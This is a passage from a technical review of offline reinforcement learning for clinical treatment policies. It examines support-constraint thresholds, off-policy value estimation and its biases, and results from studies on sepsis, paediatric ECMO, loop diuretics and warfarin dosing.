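Every form of the constraint has a threshold that someone must choose, such as a radius, a count or a minimum probability. Setting it too loosely brings back extrapolation error, while setting it too strictly leaves so few actions that the policy can't improve on what people already do.

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) ran into both problems when they extended SPIBB to several goals in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*. Their version limits how far the new policy may differ from the old one where data are scarce. In tests on 100 random grids, the loosest limit more often produced a policy that did worse than the old one on at least one goal.

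They also tried a very strict rule on the records of sepsis patients, deleting every combination of patient state and treatment that appeared fewer than 100 times. They then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on what was left. The resulting policy had an estimated survival score of 11, against 66 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 (everyone dies) to 100 (everyone survives). The deletions may explain part of this drop, because they can leave a next state with no recorded action.

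### Thresholds in published work

| Source | Setting | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Futoma and colleagues | Estimated probability of at least 3 per cent | More overlap with what doctors did makes value estimates less variable, and prohibiting rare treatments adds some safety |
| Satija and colleagues | Fewer than 10 recorded uses counts as rare and costs a penalty of 10 | Some rare treatments may be crucial to a better policy, so they stay available |
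| Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, finite states | k examples out of n, with k = 10 in their small problems | k is the analyst's prior judgement of how many examples a reliable estimate needs |
| Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, continuous states | Exclude the 2 per cent of states with the lowest estimated density | Rare outliers should not affect the targets |
| Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues | At least 5, 10 or 15 uses in a cluster | More uses justify more trust in the value estimate |
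| Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill | Radius of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 for sepsis | Estimated value and effective sample size on held-out patients decide |

Most of these reasons explain why there should be a threshold, but not why it should be 3 per cent instead of 2 or 5.

One way to choose the count, based on reasoning rather than a published rule, is to decide how small a difference between treatments the data must reveal. If the outcome is survival, about half the patients survive, and k similar patients received each of two equally good treatments, the difference between survival rates has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/k). That is 22 percentage points for k = 10, 7 points for k = 100 and about 2 points for k = 1,000. A count of 5 to 15 can therefore exclude rarely tried treatments, but it can't by itself show which of the remaining treatments is best. The regression helps somewhat with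 that comparison by using examples from other states.

### Fitted Q evaluation

To compare thresholds, an analyst has to estimate the value of each resulting policy without trying it on anyone, a task called off-policy evaluation. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced one method, fitted Q evaluation (FQE), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* because they needed to check whether learned policies met several requirements at once, such as keeping a simulated car in its lane.

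FQE works like FQI, except that the target uses the action that the policy π would take in the next state, instead of the action with the highest estimate:

y = r + γ Q̂(s′, π(s′))

After the last round, the policy's estimated value is the average of Q̂(s, π(s)) over the trajectories' starting states. For a policy that acts partly at random, each Q̂(s, π(s)) becomes the average of Q̂(s, a) over actions, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each action.

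The six-transition batch shows what this change can and can't correct. In that batch, action A leads from state 0.50 to state 0.80 without a reward. In state 0.80, the trees estimate 0.8 for A and 2 for B, but B's true value is −1. Suppose the other estimates are correct, the trees keep their cuts, and every trajectory begins at 0.50.

| Policy | FQE calculation | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
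| A, then A | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| A, then B | 0.9 × 2 | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| C | reward only | 1.0 | 1.0 |

FQE estimates the first policy's value correctly. It avoids unconstrained FQI's estimate of 1.8 because its target uses the policy's own next action. But it overestimates the second policy's value by 2.7, because its estimate for B at 0.80 also comes from examples in low states. Choosing the policy with the highest FQE value would therefore select the worst of the three.

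In some cases FQE can't detect any of FQI's errors. Suppose FQI has converged and the policy takes the action with the highest Q̂ in every state. Then Q̂(s′, π(s′)) equals the maximum of Q̂(s′, a) over actions, so FQE and FQI have identical targets. With the same batch and the same fixed trees, FQE reproduces the Q-function it is supposed to check. This also holds for constrained FQI if both methods use the same permitted sets.

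Fitting FQE to different patients removes some of the shared error, because a treatment that did well by luck in one group will probably do less well in another. But if doctors never give B in high states, neither group contains an example, so both regressions have to extrapolate. Using a different kind of regression for FQE may expose the problem, although two methods can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

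The state description is another source of shared error. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues use the same description for FQI and FQE, so any relevant fact it omits is missing from both. They also warn that FQE can be biased when its model is wrong.

FQE can still be useful for ranking policies. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2021) compared several estimators for choosing among sepsis policies, and FQE consistently gave the best ranking. FQE also took a lot of computation, so Tang proposed a two-stage selection that reduces it. A ranking can be right even if all the values are too high, as long as the errors are similar. They are probably not similar when the candidates come from different thresholds, because policies from looser thresholds rely more on extrapolated values.

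### Weighted importance sampling

Weighted importance sampling doesn't need a Q-function. It averages the recorded returns, giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. The weight of trajectory i is a product over all its decisions:

wᵢ = product of π(a|s) / b̂(s, a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action, and b̂(s, a) is the estimated probability that the behaviour policy takes it. If Gᵢ is the discounted return of trajectory i, the estimated value is

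V̂ = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For example, suppose doctors choose treatment X 80 per cent of the time and Y 20 per cent, while the new policy chooses X 40 per cent of the time and Y 60 per cent. Each use of X then multiplies the weight by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each use of Y multiplies it by 0.6/0.2 = 3. Five patients each receive two treatments, and the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

| Patient | Treatments | Weight | Return | Weight × return |
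|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, X | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | X, X | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | X, Y | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Y, X | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Y, Y | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | | 12.5 | | 10.75 |

Dividing the weighted sum of returns by the total weight gives an estimated survival rate of 10.75/12.5 = 0.86, compared with 0.6 for the doctors. Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead, which gives 10.75/5 = 2.15, an impossible survival rate. Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns.

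According to Le and colleagues, regression-based methods can be biased but vary much less than importance sampling, which multiplies one ratio per decision. Suppose a policy chooses one treatment with certainty at each decision and agrees with the doctors 80 per cent of the time, independently across decisions. After 20 decisions, only 1.2 per cent of patients still have a weight above zero. After 71 decisions, the most in Futoma and colleagues' blood-pressure data, fewer than one in seven million do.

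Futoma and colleagues found that the estimates varied too much to be usable on their real records, even though they already weighted each reward separately. In their version, the weight of an hour's reward includes only the decisions up to that hour:

V̂ = Σ γᵗ · (Σ ρₙₜ rₙₜ / Σ ρₙₜ)

The outer sum runs over hours t and the inner sums over patients n. The reward is rₙₜ, and ρₙₜ is the product of the patient's ratios up to hour t. Weighting each reward by only the ratios so far helps when rewards arrive throughout treatment, as theirs do, but not when the only reward is survival at the end. They therefore added the 3 per cent minimum probability and a penalty for policies that match few patients.

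### How many patients the estimate really uses

In the example with five patients, one patient has 72 per cent of the total weight. If that patient had died, the estimate would have been 0.14 instead of 0.86. The effective sample size measures this kind of dependence on a few patients:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The sum of the weights is 12.5, and its square is 156.25. The squared weights are 0.0625, 0.0625, 2.25, 2.25 and 81, which add up to 85.625. The effective sample size is 156.25/85.625 = 1.8, so the estimate is about as reliable as an average over two patients.

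The same records give a larger effective sample size when the policy is closer to the doctors' habits. If the policy chose Y 30 per cent of the time instead of 60, the effective sample size would be 4.2 and the estimate would be 0.68.

For sepsis, Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill consider only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the validation patients, whom they set aside for choosing between policies. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) uses the same minimum. If 80 per cent of patients survive, an effective sample size of 200 gives a margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to reject very bad estimates, but not to distinguish two policies whose survival rates differ by 2 points.

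In another test by Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, with no minimum effective sample size, the highest estimate was 96 out of 100, for PQL, which adds a state filter to BCQ. But PQL's effective sample size on the 2,995 test patients was 1.27, and its 95 per cent interval ran from 57 to 100. With the minimum of 200, PQL's estimate was 27 for the policy from the end of training and 84 for the best one saved during training.

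Even with a minimum effective sample size, selection still tends to favour poorly supported policies. In all six sepsis comparisons that used the minimum, the policies selected for BCQ and PQL had effective sample sizes between 204 and 232 on the test patients. These are barely above the cut-off, which suggests that the policies with the highest estimates were often close to it.

### Why the highest estimate favours a loose constraint

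Loosening the constraint only adds allowed actions, so it can raise the estimates even when the policy gets worse, as in the six-transition example. Choosing the threshold with the highest estimate on the training data is therefore biased toward loose settings.

The same happened in policy search on real records. When Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill widened the radius from 0.4 to 1.0, the estimated value on the training patients rose from 91.6 to 99.1. On the test patients, the estimate peaked at a radius of 0.8, while the effective sample size fell steadily from 1,278 to 543.

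Evaluating policies on held-out patients removes this automatic advantage, but loose settings are still more likely to score well by chance because their estimates vary more. Suppose a strict policy has a true survival rate of 80 per cent and an effective sample size of 400, so its estimate has a standard error of 2 points. Five looser policies each have a true rate of 75 per cent and an effective sample size of 16, so their standard errors are about 11 points. If the errors are independent, at least one of the looser policies will have a higher estimate than the strict one more than four times in five.

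More elaborate estimators don't necessarily solve the problem. Satija and colleagues used doubly robust estimators, which combine a regression with importance weights. Their unconstrained policy scored 98 out of 100 for survival, compared with 65 for the clinicians, and incurred twice the clinicians' penalty for rare treatments. A score of 98 would mean almost every sepsis patient survives, which is hard to believe.

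### Scoring well by avoiding patients with poor outcomes

A policy can have a large effective sample size and still get a badly inflated value estimate. This happens when it avoids the treatments recorded for patients who did poorly, so their outcomes don't count toward the estimate. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill call this *propensity overfitting*.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are moderately ill and 90 per cent of them survive. The other 100 are very ill and 20 per cent of them survive. Overall, 83 per cent of the doctors' patients survive. A new policy copies the doctors for the first group, so each of those patients has a weight of 1. It picks an untried treatment for the second group, so each of those patients has a weight of 0. The policy's estimated survival rate is 90 per cent, with an effective sample size of 900. If the untried treatment kills everyone who gets it, the policy's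 true survival rate is 81 per cent, which is worse than the doctors' rate.

The estimate is wrong because a policy can change how patients are treated but not how ill they are when they arrive. The weights should average 1 for each kind of arriving patient, as long as doctors sometimes use every treatment the policy uses. In the example with treatments X and Y, the average ratio at one decision is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, but the weights of the 100 very ill patients average 0.

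In the sepsis data, survival counts as 100 and death as 0, so the estimate is the percentage of the total weight assigned to survivors. About 19 per cent of the test patients died. On the training patients, policy search with a probability threshold gave those who died 0.1 per cent of the weight, for an estimated survival rate of 99.9 per cent. With the radius rule, those who died had 2.8 per cent. It seems unlikely that better treatment could have prevented nearly all the deaths, so such low figures suggest overfitting. They don't prove it, because a good policy would also avoid treatments that led to deaths.

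A separate validation group doesn't solve this. If doctors rarely give a treatment to very ill patients, those in the validation group will also have weights near zero. In a tumour simulator, where the researchers could measure the true values, estimates on 1,000 validation patients were on average 16 points too high for policy search with a probability threshold, 81 points too high for BCQ, and about 1 point too low for the radius rule. In a second version of the simulator, with a more complete state description, the error for BCQ fell to 15 points and the radius rule's estimates were 5 points too high.

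Adding a constant to every return, so that none is negative, doesn't help either. Under ordinary importance sampling, ignoring a patient would then lower a policy's estimate. But under weighted importance sampling, every policy's estimate rises by the same constant, so the ranking doesn't change.

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill prove that, under the radius rule, the weights of the patients within radius δ of any recorded patient add up to at least 1 − δL|A| at any single decision. |A| is the number of actions, and L limits how quickly the policy's probabilities can change with distance. With 25 treatments and a radius of 1, this minimum is positive only if L is below 0.04, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

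A policy's estimated value can also leave out bad outcomes when treatments are long. Suppose a risky operation cures half the patients, for a return of 1. The other half need ten further decisions between two options, and all end with a return of −5. The operation's average return is −2. Ten choices can form 1,024 sequences, so if the data include 500 patients who were not cured, at least 524 sequences never occurred. A policy that follows one of these sequences gives all 500 failures a weight of zero, and its estimated value is 1. Both options may be common at every step, so a constraint on single actions prevents this only if the state includes the earlier choices.

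### A procedure for choosing the threshold

No published study tests the following procedure as a whole. Some steps come from the studies above, and the rest are reasoning.

1. Fix the similarity rule before looking at any values. This covers the variables, their scaling and weights, and the list of radii or counts to try. The reason is that every extra version tried gives chance another opportunity to produce a high estimate. This step is reasoning.

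2. Split the data by patient into training, validation and test groups. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill use 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Splitting by hour would put almost identical records of the same patient on both sides. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues also use only the training patients to fill in missing values, scale the variables and form the clusters.

3. Measure what each threshold permits. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues suggest calculating the share of recorded states in which the policy's chosen action has support. If it is too low, they lower the threshold and run the algorithm again. It also makes sense to report the average number of permitted actions, the share of states with only one, and the share in fallback. These figures should come from the validation patients, because a training patient's own record counts towards the permitted set. Both additions are reasoning.

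4. Estimate each policy's value on the validation patients with both FQE and weighted importance sampling, and reject policies below a minimum effective sample size set in advance. The minimum of 200 has precedents, but with only a few dozen patients no policy can reach it. In that case importance sampling can't confirm the FQE result. Then calculate the average weight separately for patients who were mildly, moderately and severely ill at the start. An average far below 1 in the severe group is a warning of propensity overfitting. This check is reasoning based on Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill's analysis.

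5. Choose the strictest threshold whose estimate is within one standard error of the highest. This is also reasoning, adapted from a common rule for choosing between simple and complex statistical models. It partly offsets the advantage that chance gives to loose settings.

6. Evaluate the chosen policy once on the test patients, and publish the estimates and effective sample sizes for all the thresholds. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* goes further and repeats its selection with different minimum effective sample sizes. If a policy beats the doctors only at the loosest thresholds, where the effective sample size is also smallest, extrapolation or chance is a more likely explanation than better treatment.

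## Results on patient records

A study of patient records can measure a learned policy's agreement with clinicians, its estimated value, and its observed benefit. Agreement is how often the policy recommends what the clinicians did. Estimated value is an off-policy estimator's prediction of what would happen to patients under the policy. Observed benefit means that patients whom clinicians treat according to the policy do better than similar patients who get the usual care. A policy can score well on agreement and estimated value even if it would help no one.

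| Patients | Agreement | Estimated value | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children on ECMO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adults with sepsis | Only as charts of treatment counts | Yes | No |
| Intensive-care patients with low blood pressure | Only the share of decisions deferred | Yes | No |
| Hospital patients who need oxygen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patients taking warfarin | Yes, by medical centre | No | No, but the study relates agreement to recorded strokes and bleeding |

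### Children on ECMO

In a paper for a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues tested support-constrained FQI on the records of 78 children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a form of life support. The children's mean age was 4.7 years, and the records cover over 6,000 hours.

The state describes one hour of treatment. It contains measurements of circulation and blood gases, the settings of the ECMO machine and the ventilator, the change in each variable since the previous hour, and the type of ECMO. For each of the four controls, a change in the records counts as an action only if it exceeds a limit set by physicians:

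| Control | Limit |
|---|---|
| ECMO blood flow | 10 mL per kg per minute |
| ECMO oxygen flow | 0.1 L per minute |
| Oxygen concentration in the ventilator | 5 percentage points |
| Oxygen fraction in the ECMO gas | 0.05 |

The reward for each hour is

r = Stab(s′) − Stab(s) + neurological reward

Stab(s) is minus the weighted sum of how far eight measurements lie outside their target ranges. Blood pressure, carbon dioxide and lactate each have a weight of 2. Heart rate, acidity and three measures of oxygen each have a weight of 1.5. The neurological reward depends on an injury score, where 8 or more counts as injury. This reward is −5 for a first abnormal score, +5 for a return to normal, and between −5 and −10 for new or persistent injury.

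The stability part of the reward is the change in a child's stability, so most of it cancels out over time. If stability falls from −4 to −10 and then recovers to −4, the rewards are −6 and +6. Without discounting, they sum to zero, the same total as for a child whose stability stayed at −4.

The researchers used 100 clusters and tried count thresholds of 5, 10 and 15. They divided the children into three groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other two. They compared the method with plain FQI and with an imitation model that predicts what clinicians will do.

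| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians | Balance Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FQI | −0.18 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Constrained, 5 examples | −3.04 | 20% | 0.65 |
| Constrained, 10 examples | −3.56 | 11% | 0.63 |
| Constrained, 15 examples | −3.56 | 9% | 0.63 |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% | 0.50 |

The abstract reports that, compared with plain FQI, the constrained policy has 71 per cent less disagreement with clinicians and a 38 per cent better Balance Score, and that its estimated value is 1.28 units higher than that of imitation. These figures are correct, but each compares the constrained policy with a method that does worse on that measure. The constrained policy disagrees with clinicians more than three times as often as imitation does, and its estimated value is 2.86 units below that of plain FQI.

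### Why the constraint lowers disagreement

The constraint reduces disagreement with clinicians by construction, whether or not the resulting policy is good. Suppose that in a cluster of 42 hours, clinicians left the blood flow unchanged in 34, raised it in five and lowered it in three, and that the Q-function gives raising it the highest value.

With a threshold of five examples, the policy can recommend raising the flow and does so 93 per cent of the time. This recommendation differs from what clinicians did in 37 of the 42 hours. With a threshold of ten, only leaving the flow unchanged has enough support, and the recommendation differs in eight hours. The higher threshold lowers disagreement from 88 to 19 per cent, but this does not show which choice is better for the child.

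The Balance Score directly rewards closeness to clinicians. It is the harmonic mean of that closeness and estimated value, each rescaled from 0 for the worst result in the comparison to 1 for the best. If a policy's value score stays at 0.5 while its closeness score rises from 0.2 to 0.8, its Balance Score rises from 0.29 to 0.62. Because of the rescaling, adding or removing one policy can change the other policies' scores.

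A simple mixture is a more demanding comparison. Suppose a hospital used plain FQI for a random 23 per cent of children and the imitation model for the rest. The mixture would disagree with clinicians 20 per cent of the time, like the constrained policy with a threshold of five, and its estimated value would be about −3.4. The constrained policy's value of −3.04 is better by only about 0.35 units, instead of 1.28. The same calculation gives an advantage of about 0.4 for a threshold of ten and 0.6 for 15. So if the value estimates are right, the constrained policy's departures from clinicians' decisions do seem to be better than a random selection would be.

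### How far to trust the ECMO estimates

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues estimated the policies' values with fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which they fitted to the same children's records as the policy. They used the held-out children only for the starting states at which they estimated the values. As the previous section explained, FQE on the same data repeats many of FQI's errors, including the overestimates that led FQI to choose certain actions. This probably inflates the value of plain FQI most and that of the constrained policy less. The imitation model didn't use the Q-function to choose actions, so it doesn't benefit from these overestimates, and part of its 1.28-unit deficit may come from this bias.

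FQE ran for only ten rounds, so the estimates cover roughly the first ten hours on the machine. They can't show whether a policy prevents a brain injury that appears on the third day.

The length of each record also depends on the outcome. The researchers cut the records of children with normal neurological scores at 48 hours, but kept everything up to the last assessment for children whose injury persisted or got worse. The later hours therefore come mostly or entirely from children with injuries, and a treatment that clinicians use mainly late can look harmful for that reason alone.

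The researchers trained and evaluated a separate policy for each of the four controls, and the table shows the averages. Each evaluation changes one control and leaves the other three to clinicians. The researchers did not estimate what would happen if clinicians followed all four recommendations at once. They write that neither their value estimates nor agreement with clinicians shows that the policies are beneficial or safe.

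### Sepsis

The 2022 study by Liu and colleagues that introduced eligible actions is older but much larger, covering 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis. A policy chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors every four hours, for up to 20 steps. A policy's value is the percentage of patients alive after 90 days.

The researchers compared policy search under three constraints with two value-based methods, BCQ and PQL (BCQ with a state filter). They estimated each policy's value by weighted importance sampling on 2,995 test patients. The table gives results for the policy at the end of training and for the saved policy that did best on separate validation patients. ESS stands for effective sample size.

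| Method | Final policy (interval) | ESS | Best saved policy (interval) | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy search, eligible actions | 92.3 (90.9–95.8) | 437 | 91.5 (89.6–93.2) | 625 |
| Policy search, probability threshold | 90.2 (87.2–93.3) | 298 | 88.0 (84.8–90.6) | 372 |
| Policy search, any action with estimated probability above zero | 86.9 (83.5–89.7) | 289 | 87.7 (84.9–90.0) | 400 |
| BCQ | 25.6 (7.9–41.9) | 207 | 82.7 (78.3–86.8) | 229 |
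| PQL | 27.0 (13.4–42.5) | 218 | 84.4 (80.1–88.3) | 232 |
| Clinicians, actual survival | 81.1 (79.8–82.2) | 2,995 | – | – |

The paper calls these 95 per cent bounds, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so each interval covers 90 per cent.

BCQ is designed to stay close to what doctors do, but its final score of 26 would mean that three in four patients die. The score is low mainly because of which policy was evaluated. BCQ's best saved policy scores 83, slightly above the clinicians, and PQL improves just as much. The intervals for the final BCQ and PQL policies are also about three times as wide as one would expect from 200 equally weighted patients, so their low scores are uncertain.

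Incomplete state descriptions are another likely reason, because hospital records often leave out things that affect what happens next. In the tumour simulator, BCQ's true score rose from 14 to 83 when the researchers gave it a more complete state and a matching reward. Policy search doesn't build its estimates from one state to the next, so it depends less on a complete description.

The evaluation also favours policy search, which trains its policies to maximise the same importance-sampling estimate used to compare the methods. BCQ and PQL instead maximise their own Q-functions.

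### Can importance sampling settle the comparison?

The estimates depend on how Liu and colleagues model the clinicians' behaviour. For the results in the table, they used each patient's 100 nearest neighbours. When they used a neural network instead, the estimate for the final eligible-action policy fell from 92.3 to 86.4, with an interval from 79.7 to 91.7 that includes the clinicians' survival rate. With a network that also uses the patient's history, the estimate was 88.8.

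The ranking can also change. Among the best saved policies with the first kind of network, the estimates were 85.0 for eligible actions, 85.5 for policy search with the loosest constraint, 84.2 for PQL and 83.2 for BCQ. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Without a penalty for variable estimates, the estimate for eligible actions rose to 89.6, so the result also depends on a setting unrelated to the constraint.

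Taken literally, an estimate of 92.3 means that changes in fluids and vasopressors would cut deaths from 19 to 8 per cent. That is a very large effect, and policies can get such estimates by avoiding the treatments of patients who died, as the previous section described. An appendix also states that more than 60 per cent of the recorded trajectories ended in death, which contradicts the 81 per cent survival rate used in this comparison.

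Importance sampling can reveal when a policy's choices match the recorded treatment of almost no patients. In this study it also provides moderate evidence that restricting policy search to eligible actions works better than using a probability threshold, since eligible actions performed better in every comparison of the two. It can't show that either policy would save lives, because that requires the recorded state to include every factor that affects both the choice of treatment and survival.

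The paper shows how closely each policy agrees with clinicians only through charts of how often each treatment is chosen. For patients with severe organ failure, the eligible-action policy chose treatments similar to the clinicians' but concentrated more on high doses of vasopressors. The other methods differed more from the clinicians' choices.

### Low blood pressure

Sharma and colleagues tested Decision Points RL on intensive-care patients whose mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg at least seven times within 72 hours. The policy chooses among four levels of fluids and four of vasopressors. They trained on 500 patients, validated on another 500, and estimated values on 1,000 more. They weighted the distances between patients by medical importance.

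Decision Points RL was the only method with a higher estimated value than the doctors' own policy. The competitors were SPIBB, the joint-filter method and the density-constrained method CQL. Decision Points RL deferred to doctors more than 95 per cent of the time, so its advantage comes from fewer than one decision in 20.

Deferring to doctors makes a policy much easier to evaluate. If a policy made a recommendation at each of a patient's 58 or so decisions and doctors chose the same action half the time, practically no patient's record would match it. With only three recommendations per patient, about one record in eight would match, or 125 of the 1,000 test patients. The other methods' lower estimates could partly reflect the difficulty of reliably evaluating policies that depart from doctors at every step.

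The result also shows that agreement with doctors is a poor measure of a policy's value. A policy that defers 95 per cent of the time agrees with doctors in almost every case, but it can only help or harm through the few decisions it changes. The study didn't report how often doctors had already made the recommended choice when the policy didn't defer.

### Loop diuretics

A policy with only two possible actions is easier to examine. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid through the kidneys, on each of the first eight days in hospital. The data cover 36,570 University of Michigan hospital stays by adults who came through the emergency department and needed extra oxygen. The researchers developed the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018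 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019. The only reward, given at the end, is 100 for survival or −100 for death.

The researchers clustered 243 features per day into 60 states, then estimated how patients move between them. The policy had to avoid actions that doctors were unlikely to take in a state, and it was penalized for entering poorly covered parts of the data. After training, the researchers made the policy defer in states where neither choice had much effect on the estimated outcome. Decision Points RL, by contrast, also defers when there are too few examples.

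The final policy deferred in 36 of the 60 states and recommended the doctors' usual choice in 22. In the other two states it always recommended the diuretic, which doctors gave only about a third of the time.

| | All test stays | Stays that include one of the two states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
| Mortality under doctors | 6.22% | 3.80% |
| Estimated mortality under the policy | 5.70% | 2.22% |
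| Estimated reduction | 0.52 points | 1.58 points |
| 95% interval for the reduction | −0.03 to 1.05 points | 0.38 to 2.75 points |
| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |

These estimates also come from weighted importance sampling, and three other estimators gave similar results. The two columns show almost the same gain. A reduction of 0.52 percentage points across 6,805 stays means about 35 fewer deaths, and a reduction of 1.58 points across 2,152 stays means about 34 fewer. Almost all of the policy's estimated benefit therefore comes from two states.

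Lee and colleagues suggest that doctors held back on diuretics in these states because the patients were older and had mild kidney problems, but that high levels of BNP, a marker of heart strain, pointed to excess fluid that a diuretic could remove. Average BNP was 540 in one of the states, well above the 397 for all patients, but only 406 in the other. Alternatively, doctors may have given the drug to the patients who looked most likely to benefit or tolerate it, for reasons that the 60 states don't capture. In that case, giving it to everyone in those states would help less than estimated.

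The policy's choice differed from the average doctor's on 21 per cent of days, slightly below the 23 per cent rate at which doctors disagreed with one another. As in the ECMO study, the method partly guarantees this result, because the policy copies the doctors wherever it defers.

The researchers also removed parts of their procedure to see which ones mattered. Without deferral, but with the action constraint and the penalty still in place, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10 per cent of the validation data. Limiting the policy to plausible actions was evidently not enough to keep it close to the records over several days. With deferral but only one split of the data and one way of forming the states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.46 per cent, higher than the doctors'. Whether a learned policy appears better or worse than the doctors' can therefore depend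 on the clusters used.

### Warfarin

Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but too much of it causes bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose to keep the INR, a measure of clotting, between 2 and 3. In *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024) trained BCQ on 22,502 patients from three clinical trials and tested it on 5,730 patients from a fourth, who were treated at 903 centres in 44 countries.

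The state consists of current and earlier INR values and doses. The seven actions range from cutting the dose by more than 20 per cent to raising it by more than 20 per cent, and a generative network limits the choice to changes seen in the data. Each day with an INR in range earns a reward of 1. Since patients have tests only every few weeks, the researchers estimated the INR on other days by linear interpolation between test results.

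The researchers measured how closely each centre's actual doses matched those the policy recommended, and compared this with how the centre's patients did, rather than estimating the policy's value. They made the same comparison for a simple published rule, which changes the dose by 10 or 15 per cent depending on the INR.

| For every 10% more agreement | BCQ | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time with INR in range, in percentage points (95% interval) | +6.8 (6.3 to 7.3) | +6.1 (5.7 to 6.5) |
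| Hazard ratio for stroke, other blocked artery or major bleeding (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98) | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.98) |

A hazard ratio of 0.89 means an 11 per cent lower rate of these events. The upper limit for BCQ is 1.00 in the abstract but 0.98 in the table, so the evidence may be slightly weaker than the table suggests.

This is the only one of the five studies to relate agreement to actual strokes and bleeding. But no patient received a dose because the algorithm recommended it, and agreement could be a result of good INR control instead of its cause. When the INR is in range, the simple rule leaves the dose alone, and so do most doctors. BCQ probably does much the same. If doctors everywhere matched the algorithm at 90 per cent of visits with an INR in range and 40 per cent of other visits, a centre with half its visits in range would have 65 per cent agreement, and a centre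 with 70 per cent in range would have 75 per cent. The second centre would have higher agreement because its patients are easier to keep stable, even though doctors at both centres dose in the same way.

Petch and colleagues checked whether centres with high agreement just gave better care in general. If so, their patients on dabigatran, a drug that needs no such adjustments, should also have had fewer strokes and bleeds. The hazard ratio for these patients was 0.96, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.02, so there was no clear association. This is some evidence against better general care as the explanation, but the two intervals overlap a lot. A rough calculation from the published figures gives about a one in five chance of a difference this large even if the true ratios were equal. The check also can't rule out that some centres had patients whose INR was easier to control, because that wouldn't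 affect patients on dabigatran.

BCQ gave no clear advantage over the simple rule. It was also more aggressive. When the INR was below 1.5, it recommended raising the dose by more than 20 per cent in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for doctors, while the rule never changes the dose by more than 15 per cent. Adding age, ethnicity, other drugs and similar information to the state made BCQ's results slightly worse. Simple rules of this kind had already improved INR control in earlier studies, and anyone can check their recommendations, so the study gives little reason to replace them.

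### Moving to prospective tests

The ECMO, diuretic and warfarin researchers all call for prospective tests before anyone uses their policies. How practical such a test is depends on the size of the expected benefit and the number of patients.

For diuretics, it makes sense to test only the recommendations that differ from usual care. If the estimates are right, a trial that includes every patient would need about 32,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall in mortality from 6.2 to 5.7 per cent, while a trial limited to patients in the two disputed states would need about 1,800. The smaller trial would also test whether such patients should routinely get a diuretic, a question doctors can understand without knowing anything about the algorithm.

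A warfarin trial would have to compare BCQ with the simple rule, because beating unaided doctors wouldn't show that the more complicated method is worth having. Time in range would be a practical first outcome, since every patient contributes to it, while strokes are rare.

A trial would be hardest to run for ECMO. An international registry recorded only 2,394 paediatric ECMO runs in 2021, so a trial would need many hospitals. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues consider it ethically infeasible to test new strategies on children whose lives depend on the current standard of care, yet they say their method needs prospective validation before clinical use. As a possible first step, clinicians could review the recommendations without acting on them. This could reveal dangerous advice, but it would again measure agreement with clinicians, who this time would have seen the policy's choice.

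## Failures the constraint does not prevent

The constraint guards against bad estimates for actions that the batch hardly covers. A policy can also go wrong on actions with thousands of examples, as happened in the brain-tumour simulator of Liu and colleagues, who introduced eligible actions in 2022. The simulator let them measure each policy's true performance.

### A simulator with an incomplete state

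The simulator uses differential equations to follow a slow-growing tumour for 30 months. Each month the policy gives either a full dose of chemotherapy or none. Simulated patients differ in initial tumour size and in how the tumour grows and responds to the drug. The policy's only inputs are the tumour's current diameter, the drug concentration and the month number. The reward function subtracts a penalty proportional to the drug concentration each month and, at the end, adds a reward for how much the tumour has shrunk since the start.

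Liu and colleagues trained each method on data from 1,000 patients of the simulated doctor described earlier, who mostly follows a nine-month schedule. They repeated this five times with new data. In a second version, they added variables to complete the state and replaced the delayed reward with an immediate one. Scores use the same 0-to-100 scale as before, and PQL is again BCQ with a state filter.

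| Method | Incomplete state, final policy | Incomplete state, best saved policy | Best saved policy, doctor's probabilities estimated | Complete state, final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 13.6 | 57.8 | 92.9 | 82.7 |
| PQL | 19.6 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 100.0 |
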